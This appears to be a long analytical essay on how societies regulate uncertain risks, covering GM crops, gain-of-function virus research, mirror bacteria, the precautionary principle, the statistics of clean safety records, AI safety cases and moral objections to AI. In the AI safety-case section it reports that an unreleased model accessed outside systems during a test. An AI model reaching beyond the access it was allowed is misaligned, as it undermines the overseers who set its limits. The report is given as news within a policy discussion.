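Farmers who grow weedkiller-tolerant crops can spray a whole field without killing the crop. The Center for Food Safety's *Federal Court Sides with the Public's Right to Know* (2026), a press release from an American campaign group, points out that most GM crops are commodity crops with this trait. Repeated spraying favours resistant weeds, and farmers may respond by spraying more. Scientists disagree about whether glyphosate, the weedkiller most often used on these crops, causes cancer. In 2015 IARC classified it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA judged it unlikely to cause cancer. A study showing that GM soya is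 safe to eat does not resolve the concerns about resistant weeds or glyphosate. The EU's new regulation responds to the problem by keeping weedkiller-tolerant plants out of category 1, although it notes that conventionally bred plants with the same trait can cause the same harm.

The objection to corporate control is about economics and fairness. MASIPAG's Kenneth Cagula fears that company-owned seeds will replace traditional varieties and trap small farmers in debt. This could happen even if the crops are safe, and evidence about seed prices, licences and farm incomes could support or weaken his prediction. The objection applies less well to HIZ039 and golden rice, which public institutes and non-profit bodies developed. As Scott and colleagues observe, opponents have also resisted such crops, so dislike of large companies cannot be their only reason. MASIPAG also argues that poverty and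 falling real wages cause malnutrition and that enriched rice does not address them. It may be right about the causes, but a child who lacks iron now could still benefit from the rice.

The loss of consumer choice is a stronger objection to the new European rules. Seed from category 1 plants must carry a label, but food made from them need not. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, complains that shoppers will no longer be able to recognise such food. It says organic farmers will keep rejecting both old and new genetic engineering, at a cost that depends on the law. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026), a statement from Austria's GM-free food sector, also asks for labels and traceability. More safety data would not help these producers keep edited plants out of their food.

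People also seem to mind being given GM food without their knowledge. For three of the four foods in the American survey, participants were more disgusted when the person eating the food did not know it was modified. The researchers had not predicted this and suspect that participants were reacting to deception by the seller. A label would remove the deception and let people with an absolute objection avoid GM food without banning it for everyone else. But labelling requires keeping the crops separate and tracing them from field to shop, and some shoppers may take the label for a warning.

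## Gain-of-function research: a catastrophic risk that cannot be tested in advance

Scientists could feed GM maize to animals and look for harm, but they can't directly test whether a virus altered in a laboratory would cause a pandemic, because they would have to infect people and see how far it spread. American officials have restricted gain-of-function research, lifted the restriction and later imposed a stricter one, without ever knowing how large the risk was.

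Gain-of-function research here means work that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Scientists do it to help predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare for outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The dispute began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed nearly 60% of the people known to have caught it but does not naturally spread between people through the air. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes the main fear as an accidental release that starts a pandemic. Critics also feared that someone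 might steal such a virus or recreate it from the published papers.

### Pauses that ended when a policy was ready

In January 2012 about forty flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause so that they could explain the benefits of the work and governments could review their rules. The pause lasted a year, and the researchers then ended it in countries that had decided how to regulate the experiments, although nobody had measured the risk in the meantime.

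The US government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and H5N1 at federal laboratories that summer. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the decision and described its terms. The government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. NIH identified 18 of its projects that the pause might cover. The pause was to last until the government had completed "a robust and broad deliberative process" and adopted a new policy. Officials could meet this condition whatever the findings about the danger.

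As part of that process, NIH hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 report was most useful for comparing experiments, because it could estimate how much more dangerous an altered strain would be than a natural one if both escaped in the same way. Its estimates of absolute risk were much less certain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* quotes its estimate that an accident in this research in the United States had between a 0.002% and a 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, a fiftyfold range. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as an accident, but *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis from the same year, points out that the risk of misuse is especially hard to estimate because malicious people are unpredictable.

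Gryphon lacked basic data on how often people make mistakes in biological laboratories, so it had to borrow some error rates from other industries. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande, two members of the firm, later called for research to fill such gaps.

Federal advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review. In December 2017 the health department adopted a system for reviewing individual projects, and NIH lifted the pause. Reviewers had to judge whether a project's potential benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. So the pause ended because officials had agreed on a review procedure, although the best available estimate of the risk was still uncertain by a factor of fifty.

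### One calculation with two answers

Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the deliberations to use numbers. As an example, they multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads worldwide and by the number of people a pandemic would kill.

Federal records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. Simple models put the chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak between 5% and 60%. Combining these figures put the chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic in a year of such work at 0.01% to 0.1%. Records from one NIH institute suggested a higher infection rate, about one for every 100 years of full-time work.

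To estimate the death toll, Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's people, as past flu pandemics had, and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. In a population of seven billion, that would mean 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The paper gives a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion. The 2 million is probably a slip, because the paper's lowest expected toll, 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, fits a pandemic that kills about 20 million.

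In January 2015, Fouchier repeated the calculation for his own laboratory in Rotterdam in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started with a rate below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He reduced this tenfold to account for airtight cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs. He then reduced it further for vaccination (65% effective) and antiviral drugs (80% effective).

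Fouchier then reduced his estimate of the chance of spread a hundredfold because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus. He reduced it another hundredfold because quarantine would leave them with at most one contact outside the laboratory, instead of the usual hundred or so. Finally, he halved it because the altered viruses spread less easily among ferrets than pandemic flu does.

| Chance of | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier, for a laboratory with ten workers |
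|---|---|---|
| An infection, per laboratory-year | 0.2% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Spread from an infected worker | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than one in 33 billion |

The final results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The chance of infection accounts for a factor of about 2,000, and the chance that an infected worker passes the virus on accounts for 20,000. The chance of spread therefore matters most, and nearly all the difference in it comes from Fouchier's two reductions of 100-fold each.

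Fouchier was right that his laboratory had better protection than average. Lipsitch and Inglesby had themselves listed stronger containment and vaccination among the reasons their estimate might be too high. Past infections also give some reassurance. American laboratories reported 11 between 2004 and 2010, and *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that none of them caused a death or a second infection. But most of these laboratories were not handling pathogens altered to spread through the air.

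His estimate of one outbreak in 33 billion years is still not credible. He acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective each safeguard was, and the tenfold reduction for containment was his own assumption. He also multiplied the reductions together, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, but antiviral treatment and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would reduce the average chance of spread about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, and the workers who were not quarantined would not get the drugs either. The chance that one of his assumptions is badly wrong is far greater than his calculated chance of an outbreak.

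Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected that the infection rate could be higher than the one Fouchier had used, even if no viral infections had been recorded. They also pointed to accidental infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and argued that laboratories often fail to report infections.

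A government that accepted Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate could reasonably ban the research, while one that accepted Fouchier's could reasonably ignore the danger. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that in 2017 were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would have roughly a 1% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years. If all 14 were as safe as Fouchier thinks his is, they would start one less than once in two billion years.

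### Questions that science can ask but not answer

Better research could narrow part of the gap. Laboratories could record every spill and torn glove and regularly test workers for unnoticed infections. These data would improve the estimate of how often people become infected.

To measure how well an altered virus spreads between people, researchers would have to infect volunteers and let them mix with others. If the virus spread well, the experiment could start a pandemic. Animal experiments are a poor substitute because nobody knows how closely spread among ferrets predicts spread among people. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the question would stay unsettled for H5N1 until someone observed efficient human transmission in nature.

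Both sides use this uncertainty in their arguments. Fouchier argues that his critics exaggerate the danger, because a virus adapted to ferrets probably would not spread as efficiently between people. Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the ferret results are an unreliable guide to which natural viruses threaten people, so Fouchier exaggerates the benefits. If results in ferrets don't predict much about people, both criticisms have some merit, and the experiments are less dangerous and less useful than they first seem.

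In 1972 the American physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, introduced the term "trans-science" for questions that people can state in scientific terms but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation causes mutations. He estimated that detecting the expected effect would take an experiment with eight billion mice. Another example was the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers can calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, but they would have to run many reactors for thousands of years to check the answer directly. Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to make clear where their knowledge ended, because the remaining decision belonged to the political process.

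As in his reactor example, the chance of a laboratory-made pandemic is hard to measure because the event is too rare to count. By contrast, testing whether an altered virus spreads between people might need only a few dozen subjects, but no ethics committee could permit the experiment. The biologists who worried about recombinant DNA could put the feared bacteria into mice and check for infection, and an unfavourable result would have harmed only the mice.

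Officials can still make a reasoned decision if they also examine the benefits, which are easier to investigate. Supporters of the H5N1 experiments hoped the results would help identify dangerous natural strains early. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that scientists had never found a flu virus in people before it caused a pandemic. A mutation that experts regarded as a warning sign had appeared in some samples of the 2009 pandemic virus without making it more virulent or transmissible. Lipsitch and Inglesby also proposed comparing a research budget that includes these experiments with spending the same money on surveillance, vaccines and safer studies. If the safer budget brings about the same benefits, even a small chance that the experiments will cause a pandemic is a good reason to prefer it.

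Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, base this comparison morally on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They read it as allowing scientists to endanger human life only for humanitarian benefits that offset the risk and that no safer method could provide. This principle supports a risk-based restriction because it depends on the size of the risk and on the alternatives.

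### COVID-19 and the return of restrictions

The first known outbreak of COVID-19 was in Wuhan, a Chinese city with an institute that studied bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed ever since about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. In January 2025 the CIA favoured a laboratory origin, with low confidence. That June an expert group convened by the World Health Organization found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out a leak, because China had not supplied the data the group needed.

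The dispute nevertheless changed policy. In *Headwinds and harm*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns for restrictions, recalls that concern rose sharply with COVID-19 and the fear of a laboratory leak, although he thinks American policy changed little for several years. In May 2024 the Biden administration published rules that covered more pathogens and gave universities more responsibility for identifying risky projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace them and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The White House justified the order partly by citing coronavirus research in Wuhan.

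Even a definite answer about Wuhan would not settle the argument between Fouchier and his critics. Proof of an animal origin would not show that laboratories are safe. Proof of a leak would show that a laboratory accident can cause a pandemic, which would make very low estimates of the risk from laboratories in general hard to believe. But it would not establish the yearly risk at a particular laboratory or how well an altered flu virus spreads. If the escaped virus was a natural one that researchers had collected, the leak would be evidence more about the danger of storing viruses than of altering them.

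The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that seeks any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences for society could be serious. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and weakening a vaccine's protection against it. An independent body must review projects that might produce such an outcome and confirm that they fall outside the prohibition. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

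This policy is a risk-based restriction with some features of an absolute one. It is justified on the grounds that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh the risks, but it says nobody should do such research "in any circumstance" and does not specify what finding would end the ban. The White House must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks and problems of implementation, but the policy doesn't mention evidence that a risk is smaller than officials had thought. But a footnote says officials should weigh a project's possible contribution to vaccines and drugs against its potential harm, so benefits may still affect which projects count as dangerous.

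The definitions also leave much to judgement. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would consider the likelihood of that outcome more than trivial. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. But even with better training, regulators would not know how far an altered virus could spread after an accident.

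Federal agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance on applying the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, whose latest entry dates from 16 November, still listed NIH's guidance as pending and the affected research as paused. As in the 2014 pause, scientists affected by the 2025 suspension were waiting for officials to finish a procedure. Privately funded research is largely outside the ban, and a summary by the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the government would need further legislation to stop all of it.

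NIH is proposing to replace the recombinant DNA Guidelines it first issued in 1976. NIH (2026) describes a draft that would extend the rules to all biological hazards while reducing the requirements for low-risk research. Nearly fifty years of experience with recombinant DNA have given regulators some basis for deciding which work is low-risk, but they have no comparable record for viruses altered to spread between mammals.

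### Restraint before the organism exists

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists make some mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

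In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune defences in people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect them. Some of the signatories had previously hoped to create mirror cells. The group asked scientists not to make mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would not pose extraordinary dangers, and asked funders not to support attempts.

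Researchers discussed the proposal at meetings in Paris in June 2025 and Manchester that September. Much of the disagreement was about how early in the research to stop. A ban on complete organisms would still allow most useful chemistry, but some scientists also wanted to prevent the construction of a mirror ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who builds mirror-image enzymes, argued that mirror organisms were still a distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt work on mirror-image molecules. By July 2026 the U.S. Government had included the creation of mirror organisms in its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, making such work ineligible for federal funding.

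Restraint is easier at this stage because few people have much to lose. No laboratory has a mirror bacterium to destroy, and no company sells one. By contrast, two teams had already finished the H5N1 experiments and submitted papers when critics objected, and other groups had grants for similar work.

The scientists who called for restraint stated a condition for lifting it, but that condition may be impossible to meet in full. Researchers can test how immune cells respond to mirror-image molecules, and whether ordinary bacteria can live on the few nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. If immune cells responded strongly and the bacteria starved, the danger would look much smaller. But scientists could learn how a living mirror bacterium behaves in soil or in a human body only by making one.

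## Who must prove what, and how much an absence of harm shows

Governments will have to decide about mirror bacteria on incomplete evidence. Such decisions often depend on the burden of proof, the rule for which side loses when the evidence is insufficient.

The same evidence can lead to opposite rules, depending on who bears the burden of proof. The FDA refused to approve the sweetener cyclamate in 1980 because its maker had not proved it safe. Under the law before 1958, cyclamate would have stayed on sale, because the studies the FDA reviewed had not proved it dangerous either.

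The strength of proof required also matters. A company can meet its burden fairly easily if a few good animal studies are enough, but it can never remove all doubt. The Philippine ruling against golden rice comes close to requiring that.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many treaties and laws invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of its appeal to cases such as asbestos, where scientists established the link to lung disease too late to prevent severe damage.

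The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, but the declaration doesn't specify who has to prove what.

In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The participants complained that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the victims to prove the damage.

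The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but rejects the strong one. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones, and some patients die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency feared that the cost of limiting arsenic in drinking water would close water companies and leave their customers with private wells that contained even more arsenic. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them only because they overlook some of the risks, often those of the precaution itself.

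His objection works better against a rule that forbids anything possibly harmful than against a rule about who has to do the research. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden partly because it requires firms to investigate the risks of their products. The firm usually knows the product best and can pay for the studies, and a regulator can demand them while still weighing the losses from delay.

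In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle as a guide to decisions. He says each version must specify a kind of harm, how much evidence of it is enough, and what precaution to take. The precaution must also be proportionate, which Steel breaks down into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also count against it, and efficient if it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

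Suppose the version of the precautionary principle in use requires governments to prevent any catastrophe that scientists have good reason to fear. It supports a carbon tax, because climate change could severely harm many millions of people. The tax would also do some harm, but Steel cites estimates that it would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5% by 2050, which he doesn't consider catastrophic. The principle therefore doesn't forbid the tax it supports, so the tax passes the test of consistency and the paralysis Sunstein describes doesn't arise.

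Whether a restriction passes this test depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. A reviewer of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Steel offers a clear case on each side but no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. A ban on golden rice might fail the test if many preventable cases of blindness count as a catastrophe, but pass if only a collapse of the food supply does.

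*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) shows that it is also hard to say how much catastrophic risk is too much. Without some cut-off, even the smallest increase in risk outweighs any benefit. If regulators ignore small increases, they can approve a series of steps that add up to a risk they would have refused at the start. If they ignore all risks below a fixed level, they cannot judge products one at a time, since a hundred products could each fall below the level and together far exceed it.

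### What a clean record excludes

People who want a restriction lifted often point out that nothing has gone wrong. Statisticians can calculate how much this shows. If an accident has the same chance, p, in every trial, the chance of getting through n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is usually considered surprising if it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 shows that this is the case when p is above about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

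If none of n patients has had a given adverse event, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its risk at 3/n. The approximation is accurate enough when n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to call an operation safe after a few dozen patients without a disaster. The result is an upper limit, not an estimate of the risk, which could be far lower or even zero.

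The table applies the rule to laboratories, counting each year of work at one laboratory as one trial. The last column shows how long the trials would take 14 laboratories, the number studying airborne bird flu viruses in 2017.

| Laboratory-years without an accident | Yearly accident rates excluded | Time needed by 14 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 3% | 7 years |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% | 71 years |
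| 30,000 | Above 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 2,100 years |

Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of the chance of starting a pandemic was 0.01% per laboratory-year, so these laboratories would need two thousand years without starting one to rule out a risk that high. Mitochondrial donation has an even shorter record, with eight children who don't have mitochondrial disease. That is too few for the shortcut, and the full formula rules out only disease rates above about 31%.

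The burden of proof can decide the result. Suppose a government tolerates one accident per 1,000 laboratory-years, and its laboratories have worked for 1,000 laboratory-years without one. That record is consistent with any rate from zero to three accidents per 1,000 laboratory-years, so neither the laboratories nor their critics can prove whether the limit is being met.

Counting is seldom the only evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the count with everything else that is known, and warns that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead people who use it in later calculations. Biologists relaxed the rules for the bacterium K-12 without waiting for 30,000 incident-free years, because they understood why it was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Understanding how harm would happen can justify an estimate much lower than 3/n, if that understanding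 is correct.

### How the arithmetic can fail

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant chance of harm, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. It also assumes that someone would notice any harm.

Trials are not independent if they share a hidden weakness. A thousand laboratory-years without an accident are weaker evidence of safety if every laboratory bought the same type of safety cabinet, whose seals fail after 20 years. AI systems are an extreme case, because a company may run thousands of identical copies of one model. If a flaw appears only in circumstances that no copy has yet encountered, a thousand copies that have caused no harm are hardly better evidence of safety than one.

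The chance of harm changes when the activity changes. A laboratory's years of safe work with ordinary flu are little evidence that its first year with a more contagious strain will be safe. Similarly, an AI company's safety record with one system may be little evidence of how safe a more capable system will be.

Unnoticed harm makes a record look better than it is. If laboratories detect only one infection in ten, 1,000 years with no detected infections rule out only rates above 3%, rather than all rates above 0.3%. Delay has a similar effect. Diseases caused by asbestos usually take decades to appear, so a factory that had used it for ten years could have had a perfect record even though most of the resulting disease had yet to appear.

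### When the worst outcome is ruin

A yearly risk of up to 0.3% may be acceptable if the accident is a small fire, but if it is a pandemic that kills 20 million people, a 0.3% risk amounts to 60,000 expected deaths a year. Whether a given clean record is enough to lift a restriction therefore depends on how much harm an accident could do.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further for harms that are global and irreversible, which they call ruin. A gambler who loses everything can't keep playing, and an extinct species doesn't come back. Anyone who repeatedly takes even a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined eventually. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of surviving 10,000 exposures is 37%, and the chance of surviving 30,000 is 5%.

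The table gave the same figure, 30,000, for the number of trials without harm needed to exclude a risk of one in 10,000. If each trial really carried that risk of ruin, a society that set out to run them all would have a 95% chance of destroying itself before it finished. Taleb and his colleagues compare relying on a record without harm to thinking Russian roulette is safe because the last player survived.

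In "The Precautionary Principle" (2014), Nassim Taleb and his coauthors conclude that whoever proposes a technology that might cause ruin must show with near certainty that it is safe. They treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no benefit could offset. They apply this rule to GM crops, which can spread beyond control, but not to small amounts of nuclear power, because a reactor accident is local.

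This reasoning seems to justify forbidding almost anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, because any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. It would also justify forbidding the ban itself, since the ban might deprive humanity of the one invention that could have saved it from a plague.

Taleb and his colleagues reply that they are concerned only with harm that could spread through a whole system, and that nature's trillions of small variations show everyday acts to be safe. This covers acts such as crossing the road, but a new technology has no such record, so the reply doesn't help separate serious fears about it from fanciful ones. On GM crops, for example, they explain how modified genes could spread and why depending on a single crop is dangerous, but they mostly assert that the result could be global ruin.

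Repeated exposure to a risk makes eventual ruin certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk started at one in 10,000 and people learned enough from each exposure to halve it, the total chance of ruin could never exceed two in 10,000.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People should choose the option with the least bad worst case when they don't know the probabilities, have little to gain by gambling, find the other options' worst outcomes unacceptable, and face a realistic threat. Mirror bacteria fit the rule well because the threat is plausible and people would give up little under a ban. Steel argues, however, that such cases are too easy to teach us much about the hard ones. Advanced AI is a hard case because many people expect to gain a great deal from it.

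### Ways to end a restriction

Legislators can decide in advance what happens if the evidence stays inconclusive. An expiry date, as in the cloning commission's proposal, ends the restriction unless its supporters get it renewed, while a scheduled review leaves it in place unless its opponents persuade someone to change it. Neither method produces evidence, and legislators can renew an expiring rule out of habit, as Congress does with its rider on embryo editing.

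Drug companies gather evidence in stages, usually testing a new medicine on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands. If 3,000 patients take it without a particular side effect, the rule of three excludes rates above one in 1,000, and doctors watch for rarer effects after the drug goes on sale. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence legal controls. Regulators could reverse these steps as evidence of safety accumulates. But staging works only if an early failure stays small, and nobody can promise that for an airborne virus.

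The WTO's agreement on health measures requires such measures to have sufficient scientific evidence. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government restrict a product provisionally on the basis of the information it has, but the government must seek the information needed for a better assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, the WTO's Appellate Body held that scientific uncertainty alone doesn't trigger this exception, and that the evidence must be too limited for a proper risk assessment.

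This duty to investigate is a remedy for restrictions that, like those on solar geoengineering, prevent anyone from collecting the evidence that could end them. It would be a sensible condition for any ban based on a lack of knowledge. But the agreement doesn't define "reasonable", so a government that doesn't want to find the answer can investigate slowly.

### Safety cases and the next AI system

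Some researchers want AI developers to bear the burden of proof by writing a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to write safety cases and have a regulator accept them. The operator knows the platform best, and the regulator doesn't lose money if it rejects the safety case.

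For an AI system, the main claim might be that it can't help a user break into a bank's computers. The developer could argue that the model lacks the skill, citing tests in which experts tried hard to make it succeed. Or the developer could concede that the model has the skill but argue that safeguards would stop the attack. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by showing that the testers gave up too early.

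A safety case can also be an empty formality if people treat an absence of disaster as a substitute for analysis. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

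AI developers still assess much of the risk from their models themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks from models it has released and, in some cases, from models it uses internally. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run in August 2026 to strengthen its safeguards, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a test. OpenAI itself decided when the condition for lifting the pause was met, and it resumed the run on 28 August.

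In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such a law would shift the burden of proof only if someone outside the company could reject the company's evidence and stop the training or release. If the company only has to write and approve its own safety case, a doubtful case will usually pass.

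An earlier model's lack of incidents is some evidence that its successor will be safe, and developers may be tempted to include it in the successor's safety case. If the two models share safeguards, millions of uneventful conversations show that the safeguards work with ordinary users. People who wrongly predicted disaster from the earlier model should be less confident in predicting it from the next one, unless they can explain what has changed.

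But a record without harm is weakest as evidence about the dangers that greater ability brings. A model that can't break into a bank won't do so even if its safeguards are useless, so its good behaviour doesn't show whether they work. If its successor can, that will be the first real test of the safeguards. The rule of three doesn't apply across the two models, because the chance of harm may have changed, and another million conversations with the old model wouldn't help. The developer has to test the new model, with its safeguards on and off, before many people can use it.

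## Moral objections to AI that do not depend on risk

A safety case can persuade only people who object to an AI system because they think it is dangerous. Tests showing that the system is reliable do not address the objections of someone who thinks that a machine should not hear confessions, or that a computer-generated painting is a kind of fake. Researchers have begun to measure how common such objections are, and two of the main surveys seem at first to disagree.

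### Opponents who would not change their minds

In the preprint *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, including Yoel Inbar, who had earlier studied opposition to GM food, describe four studies. They began with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about GM organisms and vaccines. According to a co-author's summary of the same title, reposted on the blog Marginal Revolution, the analysis covered 69,890 headlines, and the sharpest rise in moralization came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. However, headlines show how journalists write, and a journalist may use moral words about a danger.

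The researchers then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would still object whatever the risks and benefits. They also tended to think that a little of the practice was as bad as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents of AI art, AI companionship and legal AI, three of the four uses it covered, disregarded risks and benefits.

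A majority of opponents can still be a small part of the public. If 60% of opponents were absolute in their opposition, those absolute opponents would make up less than 4% of the public for the least disputed use and about 26% for the most disputed.

People who objected morally to one use of AI tended to object to others, even when the possible harms were very different. Someone who objected to AI art, which might produce an ugly picture, was likely to object as well to legal AI, which might contribute to a wrongful conviction. A statistical model that gave each person a single underlying score for moralizing AI fitted the answers best. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral sentiment about AI rather than a separate view of the risks in each field. Asked for their reasons, the moralizers mostly gave practical ones, as Baron's work on belief overkill would predict. But a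 person who distrusts the companies that make these products would also answer consistently, and she might change her mind if the companies behaved better.

In the last study, the researchers invited participants back 75 or 573 days later and gave them a task that AI would help with. People whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average) used AI 42% less. Their earlier answers were more than a passing complaint, since they gave up an advantage long afterwards. The result doesn't show whether they avoided AI on principle or because they still didn't trust it.

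### Jobs that people want humans to do

Friis and Riley's survey seems to show the opposite. Support for automation rose to 58% of occupations when people imagined a better and cheaper AI, and only 12% stayed off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, reproduces scores from the paper's 1-to-7 repugnance scale.

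| Occupation | Repugnance at using AI |
|---|---|
| Priests and other clergy | 5.91 |
| People who look after children | 5.86 |
| Therapists for couples and families | 5.64 |
| Judges in administrative cases | 5.62 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| File clerks | 2.17 |

The 23,570 ratings average only about 25 per occupation, so small differences between scores mean little. But the difference between clergy and file clerks is far too large to be due to chance.

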